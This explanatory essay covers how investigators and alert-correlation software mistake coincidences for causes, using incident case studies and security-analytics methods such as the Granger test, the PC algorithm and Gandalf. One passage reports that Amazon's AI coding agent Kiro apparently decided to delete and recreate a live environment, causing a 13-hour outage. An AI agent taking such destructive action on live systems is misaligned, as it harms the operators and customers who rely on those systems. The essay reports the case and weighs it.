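These recent experiments tested students or people recruited online, and none set out to test engineers or security analysts. Specialists may do better with delays because they know how their systems work. But expertise alone doesn't guarantee that a person will recognise a coincidence. Moreno-Fernández and colleagues cite research in which irrelevant background information swayed forensic professionals, and Matute and colleagues note that even scientists sometimes develop superstitions in their daily lives.

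### When it is reasonable to notice a coincidence

*Theory-Based Causal Induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes people as remarkably good at learning what causes what, and includes coincidences in time among the kinds of evidence they learn from. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also argued in a 2007 paper that it can be rational to pay attention to coincidences. One of their examples is Edmond Halley, who noticed that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 had followed similar paths at similar intervals, concluded that they were the same comet, and correctly predicted its return.

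Using Bayes' rule, they define a coincidence as an event that strongly supports an explanation that was very unlikely to begin with, but not strongly enough to make it believable.

For example, suppose a system changes once a day and fails within half an hour of a change. As calculated earlier, this timing raises the odds that the change caused the failure about 49-fold. But if the change was to the staff canteen's menu page, the starting odds might be only 1 to 1,000. The timing raises the probability to about 5%, so the investigator should treat the timing as a coincidence for now.

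The timing of the first failure is still worth recording. If a second failure follows another change to the menu page within half an hour, the probability of a causal link rises to about 70%, and after a third it is over 99%. At that point, the investigator should look for an overlooked connection, such as a database that both systems share.

Blanco and Matute (2019), in *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, found that people consider how common an outcome normally is when they judge its cause. Participants tested a chemical that was supposed to produce a mutation in alien eggs but had no effect. The mutation appeared in 70% of the eggs, with or without the chemical. Participants who had first seen 20 untreated eggs, 14 of which had the mutation, gave the chemical an average rating of 33 out of 100, while those who had not seen them gave it 51. Even the lower rating was too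 high. In a second experiment, participants who had learned to expect few mutations were more likely to think the chemical worked. Knowing how often a service fails on an ordinary day should similarly make people less likely to blame a deployment for a failure that follows it.

Part of the illusion may also be reasonable uncertainty. Gong describes an earlier proposal by Griffiths and Tenenbaum that people in these experiments are judging how likely a connection is to exist, not how strong it is. A small number of cases can't rule out a connection. Suppose a participant in the experiment by Barreiro and colleagues starts with even odds that the drug has some effect and considers every possible recovery rate equally likely. After seeing 18 of 24 patients recover in each group, the participant should still give the drug a 23% chance of having an effect.

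Uncertainty alone cannot easily explain the ratings that Ng and colleagues collected on their two-sided scale. If participants had thought the light equally likely to cause or prevent shocks, their ratings should have averaged close to zero. The average was 39, which suggests that they either expected from the start that the light would cause shocks or gave too much weight to the times when the light and the shock came together.

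The case for noticing coincidences also depends on counting the failures that did not follow a change. Suppose the menu page changes once a day and the service fails once a day, both at random times. Over 300 days, about six failures will follow a menu change within half an hour by chance. An investigator who remembers three of these and forgets the other 297 failures will calculate that the menu page is almost certainly to blame, even though three is fewer than chance would produce.

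## How do unrelated faults get joined into one story?

An incident usually leaves several odd facts, and investigators want one account that covers them all. A story arranges the facts so that each leads to the next. This helps people follow and remember what happened, but it can also make the account more convincing without any new evidence.

### The same evidence in a different order

In 1988 the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie published an experiment on how the order of evidence affects verdicts. According to Get Revising, a website where students share study notes, 130 students each listened alone to a recording of a trial and then decided whether the defendant was guilty. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which follows the events as they happened, or in witness order, which follows the witnesses as they testified. The evidence itself was always the same,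 but the share of guilty verdicts varied widely:

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

About six students in ten voted guilty when both sides used the same order. When only one side told a story, that side did much better. Each group had about 32 students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a 47-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

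The same paper describes an experiment with a memory test. According to OnFiction (2011), a blog about the psychology of fiction, participants learned of the test only after they had read the evidence and given a verdict. Those who had voted guilty were more likely to recognise statements that belonged to a guilty story. Engineers may likewise remember an outage differently once their team has settled on a cause.

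When an incident timeline lists a deployment, then alerts, then an outage, the order alone suggests that the deployment caused the outage. The timeline usually leaves out earlier deployments that did no harm, and evidence for a different explanation may be in another team's records.

### Details that make a story less probable

Adding a detail to a story can make it seem more likely, although every detail is one more thing that could be false. The probability that A and B are both true can never be higher than the probability that B is true. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often break this rule when A looks like a cause of B.

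Researchers told 115 students about a Mr F, picked at random from a health survey of men. They asked which was more probable, that Mr F had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second cannot be more probable, but 58% of the students chose it. In another version, the second statement was that Mr F had had a heart attack and an unrelated Mr G was over 55. Mr G's age had no bearing on Mr F's heart, and only 29% of students made the mistake.

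A motive has the same effect. Students read about a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked the conclusions the police might reach by likelihood. 23% ranked "he killed an employee" above "he is a drug addict", compared with 50% when the first option included the motive of stopping the employee from talking to the police.

Professional forecasters also made this error. At a conference in 1982, one group gave an average estimate of 0.14% for the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group, asked about the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland, gave an average estimate of 0.47%.

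Some students may have misread the question about Mr F. If one option mentions his age and the other does not, a reader could take the shorter one to mean that he was 55 or younger. Each forecaster saw only one version, so this misreading cannot explain their answers, and no individual forecaster gave contradictory answers. The invasion may simply have reminded them of a way relations could collapse. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people were drawn towards the easier question of how likely the effect would be if the cause had already happened.

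An investigator can easily answer "If hackers had got in, could they have burned out the pump?" instead of "Did hackers get in and burn out the pump?" The first question is easier, and its answer is much more often yes.

Every guess added to a story makes the whole story less likely to be true, and the effect adds up quickly. If a story needs four steps and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has a 41% chance. A fifth step of the same kind lowers this to 33%, even if it fills the last gap and makes the story feel complete. Checked facts, unlike guesses, can raise the probability of the whole story.

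### Why did the market move?

Journalists have to explain events within hours, and financial journalists do so every day. In *What Moves Stock Prices?*, Cutler, Poterba and Summers (1988) listed the 50 largest one-day movements in a major index of American shares since 1946, along with the New York Times's explanation for each.

A few of the explanations were convincing, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955, after which the index fell 6.6%. But the economists judged that on most of the 50 days, the news cited to explain the movement was not particularly important. Reports from the days before and after offered no better explanation. When the index fell 6.7% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper found "no basic reason" for it. When the index rose 3.4% on 29 June 1962, the newspaper said this was chiefly because prices had fallen so far that a rally was due.

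The economists also started from the news, choosing 49 major events between 1941 and 1987, including wars, elections and assassinations. The market moved by an average of 1.46% on these events, compared with 0.56% on all days in the period. Important news therefore moves prices, but not by enough to explain the largest swings. The 1.46% figure is probably too high for important news in general, because the economists kept only events that the New York Times had described as affecting the market.

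The newspaper's explanations could still be right. Minor news can set off a large movement if many investors are already nervous, and the economists relied on their own judgement of what counted as important. But the findings show how easily a reporter can find news that seems to explain a movement. Suppose five pieces of economic news come out every day, each equally likely to be good or bad for shares. On 97% of days, at least one will match the direction the market moved.

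CBS News' *What moves stock prices?* describes a later repeat of the study that included the 2008 financial crisis and found that large movements had become, if anything, harder to tie to the day's news. But Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, in *Which News Moves Stock Prices?*, used software to sort news by type and tone, and found a much stronger relationship between news and share prices than earlier studies had. Some of those studies may have missed real links because they could not tell relevant news from irrelevant news. Even so, a strong relationship across thousands of days doesn't confirm a newspaper's explanation for any one day.

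### Three failures on 8 July 2015

Documented incidents show how such stories develop, but not how often, because writers choose striking cases, which are unrepresentative. These cases also exclude false links that nobody corrected, since the records still present those links as the true cause.

On the morning of 8 July 2015, United Airlines stopped all its flights for nearly two hours. At 11:32 the New York Stock Exchange halted trading, and while it was down, the Wall Street Journal's website failed too. *Bad day for geeks* (Fahey, 2015) reports that many conspiracy theories appeared on Facebook and Twitter. The director of the FBI told Congress that people in his business don't love coincidences, but that there did not appear to have been an intrusion.

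People on social media theorized that somebody had launched a coordinated cyberattack, and they soon found more events to add to the theory. AIwire's *The Day the Networks Died* (2015) mentions a break-in at the surveillance company HackingTeam three days earlier and an apparent series of attacks on St. Louis. It also cites a tweet from the night before, in which the hacker group Anonymous wondered whether the next day would be bad for Wall Street.

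Specialists were also tempted to link the faults. In *United Airlines is Down (!) due to network connectivity problems*, posted to a mailing list for network engineers, Ashworth (2015) named the three organisations and borrowed a line from a James Bond novel, in which a third such event is "enemy action". He may have been joking. Nearly two hours earlier, Ferguson (2015) had already posted explanations in the same discussion from United, which blamed a faulty router, and the exchange, which blamed an internal technical problem.

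The exchange soon explained that staff had installed new software on one of its trading units (Lorenzetti, 2015, *NYSE explains why it went down Wednesday*). The gateways that customers connect through did not have the matching version, so the two could not communicate properly. Staff updated the gateways before trading opened at 9:30, but this made the problem worse.

The US markets regulator, the SEC, later established the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2018). The exchange's own monitoring raised alerts from 10:45, and by 11:14, 22 of the 25 main trading units had trouble connecting to some gateways. The exchange's president ordered the halt at about 11:27. It took effect at 11:32, which to the public looked like a sudden failure.

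The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Wall Street Journal's website had apparently crashed because so many people were using it to follow the other two failures. If so, United and the exchange failed independently, and their failures then brought down the website. This explanation has the weakest support. Euronews (2015) quoted the Homeland Security secretary, who saw no sign of sabotage at United or the exchange but said he knew less about the Journal.

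A day with two prominent failures is not especially rare. If 50 well-known organisations each had one newsworthy failure a year on a random day, two or more would fail on the same day about three times a year.

### Azure and CrowdStrike in July 2024

Shortly before 22:00 UTC on 18 July 2024, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, began to fail in its Central US region. Frontier and some other airlines that relied on it had to stop flights that evening. About six hours later, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. By the time most people in Europe and America woke up on 19 July, airlines, hospitals and banks were disrupted, and many news reports described both failures as one "Microsoft outage".

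The two failures looked similar. Both involved Microsoft products, grounded aircraft, and followed a change to a live system. But Microsoft traced the Azure failure to a configuration change that cut its computing servers off from the storage that held their data. CrowdStrike traced the crashes to a file that made its software read past the end of a list in memory.

The CrowdStrike file can't have caused the Azure outage, because CrowdStrike released it hours after Azure had begun to fail. The timing alone doesn't rule out that the Azure outage caused the crashes, but the file also crashed computers that had no connection to Azure, including office desktops, and would have crashed them even if Azure had been working. An airline could still suffer from both failures in turn, so its staff had some reason to see them as one long outage.

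### Several bugs that looked like one decline

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse. Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, noted accusations that the company was deliberately lowering quality to save money. He also noted that the trouble coincided with the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, which he considered Claude's first real competitor for writing code in over a year.

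Anthropic instead found three separate bugs, which InfoQ (2025), a software news site, describes. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted the output of three models on various dates between 25 August and 2 September. The third, a hidden fault in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. Because the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different hardware, the reports did not point to any single cause.

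Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) also helps explain why users disagreed so strongly. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. After one misrouted message, a user's next message was likely to be misrouted too. Some people therefore had a terrible week while others noticed nothing, and both groups described their experience accurately.

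In its incident page *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic denied that it ever deliberately lowers quality because of demand. Outsiders had to take much of this on trust, because only Anthropic and its hosting partners could inspect the servers. Still, the details fit three unrelated bugs better than the alleged plan to save money, although only the alleged plan included a motive. The bugs started on different dates and affected different models, and corrupting a model's output doesn't make it cheaper to run.

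Something similar happened the following spring, but this time the suspicious users were partly right. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another apparent decline to three changes:

| Change | In effect (2026) | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model thinks | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices |
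| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

Anthropic made the first change deliberately, to reduce long waits. It announced the new setting inside the product and later called it the wrong trade-off. The company still maintains that it never intentionally degrades its models. That claim is defensible if "model" means the underlying system and not its settings, but a user who paid for the product and got less thinking by default might not see the difference.

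The dates also show how separate problems can look like one. The first two overlapped for 12 days. The third started six days after Anthropic fixed the second. The seven-week decline users perceived therefore included almost a week when none of the three changes was in effect, at least for people who had installed the updates.

Two complaints that looked unrelated did turn out to be connected. Some users said Claude Code had become forgetful, and others said they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug in the second row caused both. The bug deleted earlier reasoning, which also stopped the system from reusing stored work, so each request used more of the user's allowance. An investigator who had learned from the previous year to treat every complaint as a separate bug would have missed the common cause.

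Two unrelated experiments that happened to be running at the time also hid the bug. One suppressed the symptoms in most of the sessions that Anthropic's engineers tested. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

To find the third problem, the engineers removed lines from Claude Code's instructions and measured the effect of each. In one test, the line about shorter answers lowered performance by 3%. An intervention like this is much stronger evidence of a cause than timing is.

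Users could not run that experiment, but one of them, Stella Laurenzo, measured the symptoms by analysing 6,852 session files containing almost 235,000 actions by Claude (InfoQ, 2026). She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her audit was good evidence that something had changed, but it was harder to tell from records of the tool's behaviour how many changes were responsible, or whether anyone had made them on purpose.

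### Did an AI tool cause the Amazon outage?

In the cases so far, investigators mostly came to agree. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, whose cause is still disputed. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* attributes the newspaper's account to four people familiar with the matter. They said that in December engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that a service was down for 13 hours. According to The Standard, the Financial Times counted at least two outages involving Amazon's AI tools.

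Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI, and called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". It said somebody had set up a role incorrectly, giving it the wrong access permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the incident affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had asked about it. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

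Gizmodo answered that a person could have made the same mistake, but in this case an AI agent did. If the Financial Times has the facts right, this is a good objection. An agent that deletes the environment has contributed to the failure, whatever its permissions were, so its involvement was not a coincidence. Amazon's argument shows that this kind of outage can happen without AI, not that AI played no part in this one.

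Amazon may still be right about what to fix. Kiro could not have done the damage without the excessive permissions, and correcting them would also protect against a careless engineer, so they are a good candidate for the root cause under the definition in Google's handbook. Kiro's decision could be a second root cause if Amazon could change the agent so that it would not delete a live system again. The two explanations are compatible, and much of the argument is about which one to call the cause.

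The story became simpler as it spread. GeekWire noted that numerous outlets had cited it as an example of the risks of AI agents. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, mentions Amazon's explanation but attributes the outage to a malfunction of Kiro. Calling it a malfunction adds a claim, because an agent can cause an outage while working as designed if its designers never told it not to delete live systems.

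In March, a series of failures at Amazon's shopping business seemed to confirm the pattern. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) describes an internal note, written for a meeting, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to Fortune (2026), somebody deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

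The deletion can support either side. An editor might have removed an embarrassing fact, or corrected a colleague's false link between several unrelated failures. Telling which happened would require the history of each incident.

A list of outages that involved AI also cannot show whether AI makes outages more likely. If AI tools made 80% of a company's changes and were exactly as safe as its engineers, about 80% of the outages caused by changes would involve AI. To find out whether the tools are more dangerous, Amazon would have to compare how often AI-assisted changes led to outages with how often similar changes made by engineers alone did.

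## How do alert-correlation systems link alerts, and how often are they wrong?

In the incidents above, people linked the faults into a single explanation. Organisations that receive thousands of alerts a day leave much of this linking to alert-correlation software, which groups alerts that seem to share an underlying problem. The main methods rely on timing to different degrees, so they differ in which unrelated alerts they group by mistake.

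Suppose an online shop's security software raises four alerts in half an hour:

| Time | Alert | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Port scan (a check of which services a computer offers) | Attacker | Web server |
| 14:10 | File upload | Supplier | Web server |
| 14:20 | Break-in attempt | Attacker | Web server |
| 14:30 | Unusual outgoing connection | Web server | Unknown computer |

The scan, the break-in and the outgoing connection are steps in one attack. The upload is a supplier sending new product photos, so a correct system would not link it to the attack.

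### Grouping similar alerts

The simplest approach is to group alerts that resemble each other. In 2001, Valdes and Skinner, in *Probabilistic Alert Correlation*, described a system that compares each new alert with the existing groups. It gives every shared feature, such as the source, target, type of attack and time, a similarity from 0 to 1. It then takes a weighted average:

similarity = Σ(E × S) / ΣE

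S is the similarity of a feature, and E is how strongly that feature should match if the alerts are related. The new alert joins the most similar group if the average is above a threshold. Otherwise, it starts a new group.

Suppose all four features have equal weight and the only existing group contains the port scan. The upload has a different source (0), the same target (1) and a close time (1). For the type of attack, Valdes and Skinner's table gives 0.6 between a probe and a "logged" action, because sensors differ in how they use such vague categories. The upload's average is therefore 0.65. If the table also gives 0.6 between a probe and a break-in, the break-in scores 0.9, and a threshold of 0.7 would correctly add the break-in to the group and leave the upload out.

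But a careful attacker might break in from a different address. The break-in would then score 0.65, the same as the upload, so no threshold could accept one and reject the other. Operators can also set a minimum similarity for any feature, but requiring the same source would exclude the break-in along with the upload.

Timing has a limited role in this method. The similarity of two times drops to 0.5 once they are more than an hour apart, so the upload would have scored 0.525 if it had come at 15:30. A close match in time is expected only when the system combines several sensors' reports of the same event. When it reconstructs a longer attack, it can link alerts that are days apart. In one live example, it joined ten alerts from two similar addresses, spread over six days, into a single slow scan of 11 computers, which a monitor that looked only for co-timed events would have missed.

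Over three weeks of live use, the system combined 4,439 alerts into 604 groups. In a simulated attack lasting about 15 minutes, it reduced more than 1,000 alerts to about 60. These figures show how much reading the system saves, but not how often it groups alerts incorrectly. Putting all 4,439 alerts into one group would have produced the largest reduction, whether or not the alerts were related.

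### Matching what one step makes possible

Another approach relies on experts to write down what each type of attack requires and what it makes possible. The software then links two alerts if the earlier attack makes possible something the later one requires. Qin and Lee, in *Discovering Novel Attack Strategies from INFOSEC Alerts*, describe several systems of this kind, including one that Peng Ning, Yun Cui and Douglas Reeves published in 2002.

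In the shop example, a port scan reveals which services the web server offers, and a break-in requires that information. The scan came first and had the same target, so the software links the two. The break-in gives the attacker control of the server, which makes the outgoing connection possible. An ordinary upload neither needs nor provides anything on the list, so the software leaves it out, even though it happened between two steps of the attack.

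The software uses timing only to check that one step came before the next. It can still link an unrelated alert to an attack if the activity behind that alert could have helped the attacker. Suppose the shop's own security team had scanned the web server at 13:50. This scan would reveal the same information as the attacker's scan, so the software would link it to the break-in, even though the attacker never saw the results.

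Correlation software may also treat a failed attack step as successful. Qin and Lee note that attackers sometimes try to exploit a service that the target computer does not run. Security software can still raise an alert because the attempt matches an attack pattern. If the correlation software then treats the computer as compromised, it may link harmless later activity to the failed attempt.

Cui (2002) reports in *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation* that the proportion of false alerts fell significantly when analysts concentrated on alerts that the software linked to others. This makes sense because a false alert is less likely to fit into a sequence of attack steps. But the finding is about whether the alerts were real, and the software can still wrongly link two real alerts.

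The method also misses attacks that nobody has described in advance. Qin and Lee tried to make it more flexible by replacing the strict match with a probability. Their software starts with an estimate of how often one type of attack leads to another, then updates it with evidence from the alerts. For example, suppose a scan and a later break-in are related 30% of the time. If the required information matches in 90% of related pairs and 20% of unrelated ones, a match raises the probability to 66%. The security team's own scan would also get 66%, because it produces the same evidence.

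### Testing whether one alert predicts another

In *Statistical Causality Analysis of INFOSEC Alert Data*, Qin and Lee (2003) used a method based on the Granger causality test to link alerts without needing a description of the attacks. The economist Clive Granger introduced the test in 1969. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y better than the past values of Y alone.

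To apply the test, the software counts each type of alert in every minute. It then makes two predictions of the number of Y alerts in a given minute. One uses only the number of Y alerts in each of the previous p minutes, and the other also uses the number of X alerts in those minutes. If R₀ and R₁ are the sums of the squared errors of these two predictions, and N is the total number of minutes, the strength of the link is:

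g = [(R₀ − R₁) / p] / [R₁ / (N − 3p − 1)]

A large g means that adding X reduced the errors by more than chance alone normally would. The software ranks the alerts that pass this test and keeps the strongest few as possible causes.

This method uses only timing as evidence, so it can easily link unrelated alerts. Suppose the supplier's uploads raise an alert every hour on the hour, and a backup raises one at ten past each hour. If the software looks back 15 minutes, that window excludes the backup's previous alert but includes the upload alert, which predicts the backup alert perfectly, so the test would find a very strong link. If the software looks back 60 minutes, the backup's own previous alert predicts the next one equally well, and the link disappears.

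In *On the use of different statistical tests for alert correlation*, Maggi and Zanero found that the Granger test is highly sensitive to a setting that is hard to estimate, and they considered this a serious problem.

The test can be even more misleading for one-off alerts. If the upload and the break-in each happened only once in five days, ten minutes apart, predicting the break-in from the upload would produce no errors, so R₁ would be zero and g would be infinite. The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which they don't in a record with one alert and thousands of empty minutes. Investigators should therefore use the test only for alerts that recur many times.

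In their 2004 paper, Qin and Lee tested the method on simulated worm attacks provided by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the part of the network they describe in detail, they combined repeated alerts into 370 types and removed 255 as background noise. They compared each of 15 important types with the other 114 that remained. If none of the alerts were related, about six of the 114 comparisons for each important type would pass by chance at the usual 5% significance level.

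| | True links found | Reported links that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Granger test alone | 95.06% | 12.6% |
| Granger test with knowledge of attacks | 97.53% | 6.89% |

The paper gives no counts, but 77 and 79 out of 81 true links would produce the percentages in the middle column. In that case, the Granger test alone reported about 11 false links, and the combined system, which also uses knowledge of what attacks can do, reported about six. Qin and Lee trusted this knowledge more than the statistics. In the combined system, a link supported only by the Granger test could score at most 0.72 out of 1.

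Qin and Lee explain in a footnote that readers should interpret "causality" in alert correlation as correlation. They say one attack step "causes" another only in the sense that the second follows from the first in the attack, so the 12.6% figure is not quite a rate of false causes. They also acknowledge that simulated data are a limitation, because real attacks are subtler and real networks are noisier.

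### Learning a causal graph

Some software tries to learn a causal graph, a map of which measurements affect which others, from continuous measurements such as disk activity and page delays. It then starts from the symptom, such as slow pages, and follows the links backwards to a likely root cause.

A common method is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every measurement to every other. It deletes links between measurements that have no clear correlation, then deletes any whose correlation disappears when it holds other measurements fixed. This second step is the check for a common cause that follows from Reichenbach's principle. Finally, the algorithm uses patterns among the remaining links to work out some of their directions.

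Suppose that after breaking into the shop's server, the attacker copies files. The copying makes the disk busy and also slows the site's pages by filling the network connection, but the busy disk does not itself slow the pages. Disk activity and page delays each have a correlation of 0.8 with the amount of copying, and 0.64 with each other. If r is a correlation, X is disk activity, Y is page delays and Z is copying, the correlation between X and Y with Z held fixed is:

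(r_XY − r_XZ × r_YZ) / √[(1 − r_XZ²)(1 − r_YZ²)]

The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so the algorithm correctly deletes the link between disk activity and page delays. But the shop is unlikely to measure the attacker's copying directly. If it uses total outgoing traffic instead, the two correlations with Z might be only 0.6. The partial correlation is then 0.44, which passes the usual significance test with 30 readings, so the algorithm keeps the false link. An imprecise measurement of a common cause may not be enough to rule out a direct link.

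The basic form of this method ignores the order of events. Shuffling the 30 minutes of readings would produce the same graph, as long as each minute's readings stayed together. Other versions include earlier readings, which gives them some of the weaknesses of the Granger test.

Unrelated measurements also get linked by chance. Among 100 unrelated measurements there are 4,950 pairs, and about 250 of them would pass the first check at the 5% significance level. Later checks remove some of these, but measurements that drift produce many more because of the nonsense correlations described earlier. A single false link can send the search for a root cause to the wrong service.

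Another option is to build the map from known dependencies between parts of the system. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Gandalf*, rejected this for Microsoft's Azure because Azure was growing too fast for anyone to easily build an accurate map. They used the locations of failures instead.

### Gandalf: combining time and place

Gandalf is a system that determines whether a rollout (a gradual deployment of new software across many machines) has caused a fault. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day at the time, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received more than one a day. When a fault appeared, several recent rollouts could usually have caused it.

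A gradual rollout leaves more evidence than a single deployment, because it reaches different machines at different times. If the new software causes a fault, the fault should appear on machines in the order they receive the software, whereas an unrelated fault would match that order only by chance.

Gandalf uses the previous 30 days of data to estimate how often each type of fault normally occurs. It starts its analysis when the number of faults is more than four standard deviations away from the forecast. Each fault counts as a vote for every rollout that reached the same machine before it, and as a veto against every rollout that arrived after it. The vetoes help prevent rollouts from being blamed for problems that already existed. In one case, containers (packages of running software) failed both before and after an update on more than 200 clusters. The cause was defective firmware, but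 a monitor that counted only the later failures could have blamed the update.

Gandalf counts votes over four periods after the rollout reached each machine: one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since. If P is the number of votes in a period and B is the number of vetoes from the 72 hours before the rollout, the score for timing is:

Σ w × log[(P − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

The weights w are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so faults soon after a rollout count most. Periods in which P is not greater than B add nothing. The following scores, which use natural logarithms, are for a fault that hits 20 machines after each of four different rollouts:

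| When the rollout reached the machines | Same fault in the three days before | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour before they failed | None | 46 |
| Two days before they failed | None | 9 |
| Less than an hour before they failed | 5 times | 15 |
| Less than an hour before they failed | 20 times | 0 |

Five earlier faults reduce the score by about two-thirds, and 20 reduce it to zero. Gandalf can still attribute a fault to a rollout from two days earlier if no recent one explains it. In one case, machines crashed between 24 and 72 hours after a network update, while many other updates were under way. Gandalf correctly identified the cause as the network update, whose firmware upgrade had skipped one hardware version.

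Gandalf then checks where the fault occurred. It divides the number of machines that had the fault during a rollout by the number that had the fault anywhere, and ignores the rollout if the result is below 0.8. Suppose 100 machines have a fault, and rollout A had reached 95 of them but rollout B only 40. Gandalf would rule out B, even if its timing suggested that it caused the fault.

When many rollouts happen at once, comparing the machines that failed with the machines each rollout had reached can help a lot in identifying the cause. Suppose nine rollouts that did not cause the failures have each reached a random half of the machines, and 20 machines fail. The chance that a particular one of these rollouts had reached at least 16 of the 20 is about 0.6%, and the chance that any of the nine had is about 5%. The comparison doesn't help if the rollouts reach the same machines in the same order.

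Among the rollouts that pass this check, Gandalf attributes the fault to the one with the highest timing score. It gradually reduces the scores of old rollouts, because a fault that returns after engineers fixed one bug may have a new cause. A separate program, trained on past cases, then determines whether the damage is serious enough to stop the rollout.

### How well Gandalf worked

Li and colleagues report that in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in rollouts of software on the machines that run customers' programs, and 92.4% of its decisions to stop these rollouts were correct. If the 155 failures were all of its correct decisions, it also wrongly stopped about 13 other rollouts. The paper gives its recall, the share of bad rollouts that it caught, as 100%. But this means only that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed smaller problems.

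The figures are clearer for the services that manage those machines. Gandalf evaluated more than 1,200 rollouts to individual regions and reported 39 incidents. Two of these were false alarms, so 94.9% of its reports were correct, as the paper states. It also missed two real problems. The paper gives a recall of 99.8%, but these counts imply that Gandalf caught 37 of 39 bad rollouts, or 94.9%. The 99.8% figure matches the share of its approvals that were correct, about 1,159 out of 1,161.

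Gandalf wrongly linked faults to only about 0.2% of the harmless rollouts. This figure resembles a false-link rate but probably understates the true one, because many of those rollouts may have had no nearby fault to be linked to.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed. Adding the check on location increased the share of correct decisions by 77%. The paper does not say whether this is a relative increase, which would put the share without the check at about 52%, or an increase in percentage points, which would put it at about 15%. Removing the gradual reduction for old rollouts lowered the share by 58.8%, and removing the vetoes lowered it by 8.7%. The exact lengths of the time periods made little difference. Timing was useful but not accurate enough on its own.

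Gandalf also relied on engineers' knowledge. Engineers could specify that a certain error usually meant a bug, or that machines were expected to restart during an update, and they had adjusted the importance of 47% of the fault types. In a test on rollouts from early 2019, removing the adjustments for new fault types lowered recall by 73.2%.

Some of the remaining mistakes were hard to avoid. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder but caused no immediate problems. Later, a customer's update tried to use the folder and failed, so Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update. That update matched the failure in time and location and had triggered it, but the root cause was the earlier update.

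People can also be too quick to dismiss a real link. Gandalf stopped an update to one service because another service had begun to fail. The team responsible for the update said from experience that the failures were unrelated and asked to continue. After Gandalf stopped the update again in the next group of regions, the team investigated further and found that the update had caused the failures.

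These results are from 2018 and early 2019, and Microsoft employees wrote most of the paper about their own product. Engineers who had seen Gandalf's evidence also helped judge whether it was right, and that evidence may have influenced them. The results are still much stronger evidence than a simulation, because Gandalf made decisions about real rollouts while many others were in progress. Of the rollouts it stopped, 99.2% were still in test environments, where most of its false alarms also occurred.

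### Why the error rates are hard to compare

Published error rates often use different denominators, so the same mistakes can produce different figures. Suppose a system compares 1,710 pairs of alerts, of which 81 are truly linked, and reports 77 of the true links and 11 false ones. The 11 false links are 12.5% of the 88 links it reported, but only 0.7% of the 1,629 unrelated pairs it compared.

As with the earlier monitor that was right 80% of the time, the first figure gets worse when more of the pairs are unrelated. On a network with ten times as many unrelated pairs, the same false-link rate would produce about 110 false links alongside the 77 true ones. A result from a quiet test network is therefore a poor predictor of how many false links an operator will see on a busy one.

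The systems also have different tasks. Some group related alerts and others name the cause, and software can get one right and the other wrong. It might correctly group the port scan, the break-in and the outgoing connection but name the outgoing connection as the cause, or it might name the right cause but wrongly include the supplier's upload in the group. Gandalf decides whether to stop an update, which is somewhere between the two tasks. It once correctly stopped an update in a French region because of a bug that another component had introduced but only the update exposed.

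Tests of root cause analysis usually inject a single fault into an otherwise healthy system. Almost every anomaly in the records is then a consequence of that fault, so there are few unrelated anomalies to link to it. A crude method can therefore score very well. If every test contained one deployment and that deployment always caused the failure, a program that blamed the latest deployment would always be right. In the earlier example with ten changes in the half-hour before a failure, the same program would be right 7% of the time.

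A test of false links also needs negative cases, in which the suspected cause was not the real one. In *Red Tide Revert*, a talk about work at the web company Automattic, Newman describes a small test that included them. A language model judged whether a change to the company's code had caused an error in its logs. The test had 14 hand-picked cases and 14 negative ones, and in its best run the model judged 26 of the 28 correctly.

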